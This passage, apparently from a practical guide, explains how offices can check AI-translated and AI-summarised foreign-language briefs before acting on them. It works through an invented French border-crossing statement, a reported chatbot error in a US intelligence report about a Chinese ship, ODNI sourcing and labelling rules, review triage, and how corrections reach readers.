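> The Interior Ministry says the Tarsel crossing will be able to reopen to aid convoys on 14 March and take 40 trucks a day. Mine clearance on the access road is under way. The regional prefect, Anna Velk, considers the date premature.

Suppose that the model reading the original makes one mistake of its own:

| Question | Answer from the original | Source words | Answer from the brief | Result |
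|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who announced the news? | The Interior Ministry | *Le ministère de l'Intérieur indique* | The Interior Ministry | Match |
| How certain is the reopening? | The crossing will be able to reopen | *pourrait rouvrir* | The crossing will be able to reopen | Match, but both are wrong |
| Does the reopening depend on anything? | Yes, on completing mine clearance on the access road | *à condition que le déminage de la route d'accès soit achevé* | Not stated | Difference |
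| Has mine clearance begun? | Not stated | None | Yes | Difference |
| Is 40 trucks a day a minimum, a maximum or neither? | A maximum | *au plus 40 camions par jour* | Neither | Difference |
| Does anyone object to the date? | Yes, the regional prefect, Anna Velk | *La préfète de la région, Anna Velk, s'est opposée à cette date* | Yes, the regional prefect, Anna Velk | Match |

The logistics chief can find three problems without knowing French. The missing condition matters most to her, because the brief mentions the mines but doesn't make clear that the reopening depends on clearing them.

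The table doesn't show the lost hedge, because both models misread *pourrait* ("could") as *pourra* ("will be able to"). She can find it by looking up the source word *pourrait*, or by asking a system from another developer what the verb form means. Either should give her "could". She can't look up every word, so she should check the words behind answers that would change her decision, including answers on which the models agree.

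No published study seems to have tested this version with decision makers. AskQE found that answering from an English back-translation worked better than answering directly from the foreign text, and this version loses that advantage. Asking the questions in French and translating only the short answers might help, but a model that reads Khmer badly will also answer questions about a Khmer decree badly.

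## Reviewing a brief before anyone acts on it

A question-answer table may show the logistics chief that a claim is doubtful. An office has to decide in advance who should look into such a claim and whether the trucks wait in the meantime, because people find it easy to act on a brief that looks finished.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report written with the help of AI nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The ship was supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, CNN reported in September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

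Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives a fuller account of how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that this format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

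Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military planes were in the air when officials examined the intelligence behind the report. They found the chatbot's error and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

This was a failure of review and not, as far as anyone knows, a translation error, since the published accounts don't mention translation or the language of the manifest. Those accounts all rely on CNN's four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

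The story changed as other outlets shortened it. CNN reported that officials "dug deeper" into a report the analyst had put together, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the chatbot for misidentifying the cargo, but the article's one-line description blames the analyst. These misattributions occurred without any translation, since the outlets were all working from English into English. The Post's version could do real damage, because a commander who read only that might conclude that analysts catch their own chatbots' mistakes.

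### Tracing each claim to its source

A link from the cargo claim to the manifest would have let any reader compare the two. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, already requires US intelligence analysts to add a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. The endnote should lead to the most original source that has the information "in a form appropriate for use in analysis".

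That wording is ambiguous for foreign-language material. An analyst who knows no French could argue that the English translation is the appropriate form, and a reader who followed the endnote would then find the same mistranslation as in the brief. An endnote to the Tarsel statement should therefore give both the French sentence and the translation.

The directive covers only the types of finished analysis that agencies have put on a central list, so a quick report from a military command may fall outside it. In an emergency, it also lets an agency send out a product without full sourcing if the agency reissues it with the sources within 30 days. A boarding can be over in an hour, and sources added after that are useful only to an inquiry, though the delay may be reasonable for an assessment of an election.

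### Separating what the source reports from what the analyst infers

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) require analysts to separate intelligence information from their own assumptions and judgments, and to consider plausible alternative explanations. Suppose the report on the ship had read, "The manifest lists these goods. A chatbot infers that they are for a nuclear weapons program." A reader would have known which sentence to question, and might have asked what else the goods could be for.

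The standards also define probability terms. "Unlikely" means a chance of 20% to 45%, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. These definitions help analysts state their own forecasts but can distort summaries of what a source said. If someone changes "could reopen" to "is likely to reopen" to match the house style, readers will think the French ministry put the chance above 50%. The brief should keep the ministry's hedge and put the analyst's estimate in a separate sentence, such as "The ministry says the crossing could reopen on 14 March. We consider this unlikely because mine clearance is behind schedule."

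ODNI approved these standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. An office that wants to borrow from them should check for newer versions, because the archived list of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* has a notice that the policies are under review.

### Marking machine-written text

Officials apparently didn't learn that AI had helped write the ship report until they looked into it. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires intelligence agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the information they receive. Agencies can skip the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods.

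This rule may not have applied to the analyst. Most of the directive does not apply to free public chatbots that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, and CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The exemption is hard to justify for anything that ends up in a report, because readers need the warning at least as much when the tool is free.

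If every brief carries a label that reads only "AI-assisted", readers soon stop noticing it. They need to know what the AI did, because translating a sentence, shortening it and drawing a conclusion from it carry different risks. Federal News Network reported that ODNI issued a more detailed standard in December 2024 for citing public and commercial data, including AI-powered services. According to a summary by Pangea Research, analysts must cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge its contribution, since a different model version or prompt can change the result. On a brief, one line is enough: "Translated and summarized from French by [system and version] on 9 March. Nobody has compared it with the original."

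### Returning to the original, and the power to stop

These directives govern how analysts write, so they don't require a commander to have someone reread the original before an operation. They do give intelligence staff the right to challenge and reject AI findings, but that right is of little use to a junior analyst who starts to doubt a report after the planes have taken off.

Professional translators have a stricter routine. The 2015 edition of ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, requires a second person who knows both languages to compare the translation with the source text before delivery. Reading the translation alone is a separate, optional step. The standard doesn't cover machine translation that a person has edited, which falls under ISO 18587. Comparing every text with its source would catch many of the errors in AI briefs, but it takes as much work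 for trivial texts as for important ones. A reviser also checks only whether the translation is accurate, not whether the source justifies the decision someone plans to base on it.

For irreversible actions, an office can combine the two traditions. A person who reads the language checks the original passage behind each deciding claim, and a named official can halt the action until that has happened. Being unable to trace a deciding claim to the original is reason enough to wait, and the official shouldn't have to prove that the brief is wrong. In the ship case, somebody had the authority to stop, but the accounts don't explain what made officials look when they did, which may have been a procedure or one person's hunch. Schuler, citing CNN, writes that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output.

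### Deciding who reviews which brief

Few offices have enough linguists to check every brief against its source. Review can also take far longer than writing. An analyst may get machine-generated results in seconds and then wait hours or days for others to validate the sources and approve the product, as The Cipher Brief observes. ODNI's analytic standards allow for this by letting agencies apply them in a way that suits a product's purpose, sources, deadline and readers. For foreign-language briefs, four questions can do the sorting:

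- Consequence: what happens if a deciding claim is wrong?
- Reversibility: can anyone undo the action once the error comes to light, and at what cost?
- Language: how did the system do in the office's own test of this language and type of document?
- Time: when does the decision fall due, and which reviewers can the office reach before then?

A brief goes to a linguist if an error could cause serious, irreversible harm, however well the system tested in that language. It also goes to a linguist if the decision is important but reversible and the system either tested badly in the language or was never tested in it. A subject expert is necessary when even a perfect translation could be misunderstood, as with a chemical on a manifest or a term in a contract. But the expert can't detect a mistranslation without knowing the language, so a linguist has to check the passages the decision depends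 on first. Automatic checks are enough when the system tested well in the language and the reader either won't act on the brief or could easily undo the action.

Here is how the scheme would sort some invented briefs:

| Brief | If it is wrong | Language and time | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's manifest, before a boarding | People may die, and nobody can undo it | Any language, a few hours | Linguist, then an expert on the cargo |
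| The Tarsel statement, for the logistics chief | Trucks may wait at a closed crossing or meet mines | French, tested well, two days | Linguist, for the deciding sentences only |
| A Khmer decree on import duties, before a purchase | The agency overpays but can cancel the order | Khmer, tested badly, two weeks | Linguist, then a customs expert |
| A French manual for a water pump, before a repair | The pump stops and the engineer tries again | French, tested well, one day | Engineer, with automatic checks |
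| A daily digest of the Spanish press, for background | A reader gets a wrong impression | Spanish, tested well, one hour | Automatic checks |

The Tarsel statement shows why the possible harm from an error has to count for more than the difficulty of the language when deciding what to check. The statement is in French, which is easy for current models, but a summary that left out one condition could send drivers onto a mined road.

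When the deadline is short, the linguist should read less, but should still be consulted. A linguist can go over *pourrait rouvrir* and the clause about mine clearance by phone in less than a minute. If nobody who knows the language is available, the decision maker can often choose a reversible step, such as loading the trucks but not sending them.

The route also depends on how people use the brief. Someone may later base a sanctions decision on a sentence in a press digest that passed review only as background. The label should therefore state which use the review covered, and anyone with a new use for the digest should go through the four questions again. As Pangea Research describes them, ODNI's rules for open sources set sourcing requirements by type of product, with lighter ones for a daily media summary than for a full assessment. They don't quite solve this problem, because a reader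 can make a bad decision from either.

### What a check catches and what it costs

Suppose an office produces 200 briefs a week and six of them contain a consequential error. An automatic check catches 70% of those errors and wrongly flags 10% of the other briefs:

errors caught = 6 × 0.7 = 4.2

errors missed = 6 × 0.3 = 1.8

false alarms = 194 × 0.1 = 19.4

About 24 briefs go to a reviewer, and about two misleading ones pass. At 20 minutes each, reviewing the flagged briefs takes 8 hours, compared with 67 hours for all 200. However, the error rate among the briefs that pass falls only from 3% to 1%. If each error has an independent 70% chance of detection, all six will be caught in only about one week out of eight.

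Fewer than one in five flagged briefs contain a consequential error. A reviewer who opens four good ones in a row may start to skim, so the flag should identify the suspicious claim. The calculation also assumes that reviewers find every error in the briefs they receive, but real reviewers miss some.

So the check shouldn't decide what happens to the most dangerous briefs. If ten of the 200 could lead to an irreversible action, a linguist should see all ten whether or not the program flags them. The office should also have a linguist review a few randomly chosen briefs that passed, since it has no other way to learn how many errors the check misses.

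### When a second check adds little

Adding a second program with the same accuracy looks like an obvious improvement. If its misses have nothing to do with those of the first, it will catch 70% of the remaining 1.8 errors and leave about 0.5. But two programs often miss the same errors. The formula for two translation systems failing on the same sentence applies here too, with *r* as the correlation between their misses:

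errors that both miss = 6 × (0.3² + r × 0.3 × 0.7)

The table assumes that an alarm from either program sends a brief to review, and that their false alarms are unrelated.

| Second check | Errors missed | Briefs to review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 24 |
| Unrelated misses (r = 0) | 0.5 | 42 |
| Partly shared misses (r = 0.5) | 1.2 | 42 |
| Identical misses (r = 1) | 1.8 | 41 |

In the last row, reviewers do about 70% more work and find nothing new. The office may be worse off than the table shows, because two clean results make people more confident.

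Checks that have something in common tend to miss the same errors. Two programs that read the same English translation will both accept its mistakes. If both programs start from the claims in the brief, they will overlook omissions, even if they use very different models. It is better to pair a claim-by-claim check with one that starts from the source and looks for each important point in the brief. Human reviewers can also miss the same errors, especially if the second sees the first one's verdict before reading the text.

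AI processed the ship report twice, but the second time it changed only the report's form. A second step is a check only if it involves re-examining the evidence.

### The dispute over human linguists

Michal Rahimi, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in June 2026, calls AI a "false hope" for language needs in war zones. Rahimi blames the shortage of military linguists in Britain and the United States on decades of poor decisions. From 2004, England made languages optional in the exams pupils take at 16, and within 20 years modern languages made up less than 3% of A-levels, the exams at 18. Later spending cuts shrank the British military's linguist programs, which it had started in a rush during the Second World War when it noticed that it had hardly any speakers of Japanese and German.

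This history is a warning against letting the supply of linguists shrink further because AI seems to meet the need. A country can buy translation software in a week, but people take years to learn a language well enough to question a translation. Only linguists can test the software, too, and a new war may involve the languages the software handles worst, such as Dinka or Kanuri.

The same shortage is also the argument for machine reading. A few hundred linguists can't read everything a foreign country publishes, so without a machine's summary, material often goes unread. Fortune (2024) describes Sable Spear, a 2019 operation in which a contractor gave US agencies AI-written summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases. The project's coordinator at the Defense Intelligence Agency said the work would have been impossible without AI. Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command,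 has said that faster AI-enabled analysis allows missions that weren't feasible before, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

Both statements come from people who ran or used such systems, and neither includes an error count. The ship report came from an analyst in Bradley's own command. In the same remarks, Bradley warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' trust in digital information. A system that reads more foreign material will also take in more of what such actors plant. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that other senior officers have urged caution about AI on the battlefield.

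An invented example shows how much it matters to compare a program's misses with what linguists would miss without it. Of 10,000 foreign documents, 50 are important, and the linguists have time to read 300. If they choose at random, they can expect to find one or two of the 50. Suppose a program flags 70% of the important documents and 2.5% of the rest. The linguists can read all 284 flagged documents in full, and 35 of those are important. The program misses 15 important documents, but linguists choosing at random would miss 48 or 49. Real linguists choose better than at random, so the true gain would be smaller, though probably still large.

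The gain depends on the linguists reading what the program finds. If the office dismisses the linguists and sends the 284 summaries straight to decision makers, Rahimi's objection applies in full. Machine reading is therefore easiest to defend when it is used to find documents and hardest when it is the last reading before an irreversible act.

### Asylum decisions without a linguist

Asylum files show what can happen when nobody who knows the language checks a translation before a decision. Respond Crisis Translation says that applicants often depend on machine translation for the hundreds of documents in a file because there is too little money for human translators. Officials then compare the documents with one another and with the applicant's account, so a translation error can look like a lie.

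In an invented example, an Afghan applicant writes that soldiers came in Hamal, the first month of the Afghan calendar, which begins in late March. The translation has "January", the first month of the Western calendar. At the interview, the applicant correctly says it was spring. The English file now contains two dates, and the official sees a contradiction that doesn't exist in the original.

The group's linguists and lawyers try to repair such damage by appealing denials that they trace to mistranslation and filing expert declarations about the language to reverse deportation orders. The group is also building a system to track these cases, but its account of this work doesn't include a count, so nobody can derive a rate of wrongful denials from it. The remedies it describes all come after the decision, when the applicant may already be facing removal.

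Under the triage above, every such file would go to a linguist, because the harm from an error is serious and hard to reverse. If an agency can't afford that, it can at least have a linguist check the passages behind any apparent contradiction before holding it against the applicant. This takes much less work than translating the whole file.

### Corrections that reach the reader

Even a good review process will miss some errors, and correcting a file doesn't help someone who has already read the old version. An organization can have accurate information that never reaches the people who act. In late February 2026, a US missile strike on a school in Iran killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, investigators found that the military had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and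 that its systems did not communicate with each other.

ODNI's rules cover part of the problem. Under the analytic standards, analysts must explain how a major judgment differs from earlier ones, and a recurring product such as a daily crisis report should note any change. The AI directive requires agencies to have a process for responding to inaccurate outputs. But neither requires an agency to find everyone who read the false version. An office that produces briefs can do so if it prepares beforehand:

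1. Give each brief a version number and keep a list of who received it. Ask recipients to report when they forward it.
2. When a consequential error comes to light, call the people who might act on it before rewriting anything. Send the written correction to everyone on the list through the channel that carried the original.
3. Ask those who might act to confirm that they have read it, and call again if they don't answer.
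4. Find the later briefs that drew on the faulty one and correct them too. Remove the old version from any collection that an AI system searches, or the error may return in next month's brief.

The last step is possible only if every brief records its sources. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) describes good sourcing as a way to help readers find the sources and quickly decide whether to reuse a product. The same records let an office trace an error into later work.

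If reviewers phoned about every slip, people would start to ignore the calls. An error graded as major justifies a written correction the same day, while a minor one can wait for the next version.

The wording matters because people often go on relying on a claim after they learn that it was false. A correction that reads "an updated version is available" leaves them to hunt for the change. For a Tarsel brief that dropped the condition and the hedge, the office could send this:

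> This is a correction to our brief of 9 March. We wrongly wrote that the Tarsel crossing will reopen on 14 March. The ministry says it could reopen (*pourrait rouvrir*), and only if mine clearance on the access road is complete. Do not send trucks based on our earlier brief. Please reply to confirm that you have read this.

A note about the decision should also record who can still reverse it. If the trucks have already left, for example, the logistics chief needs the drivers' phone numbers more than a better brief.
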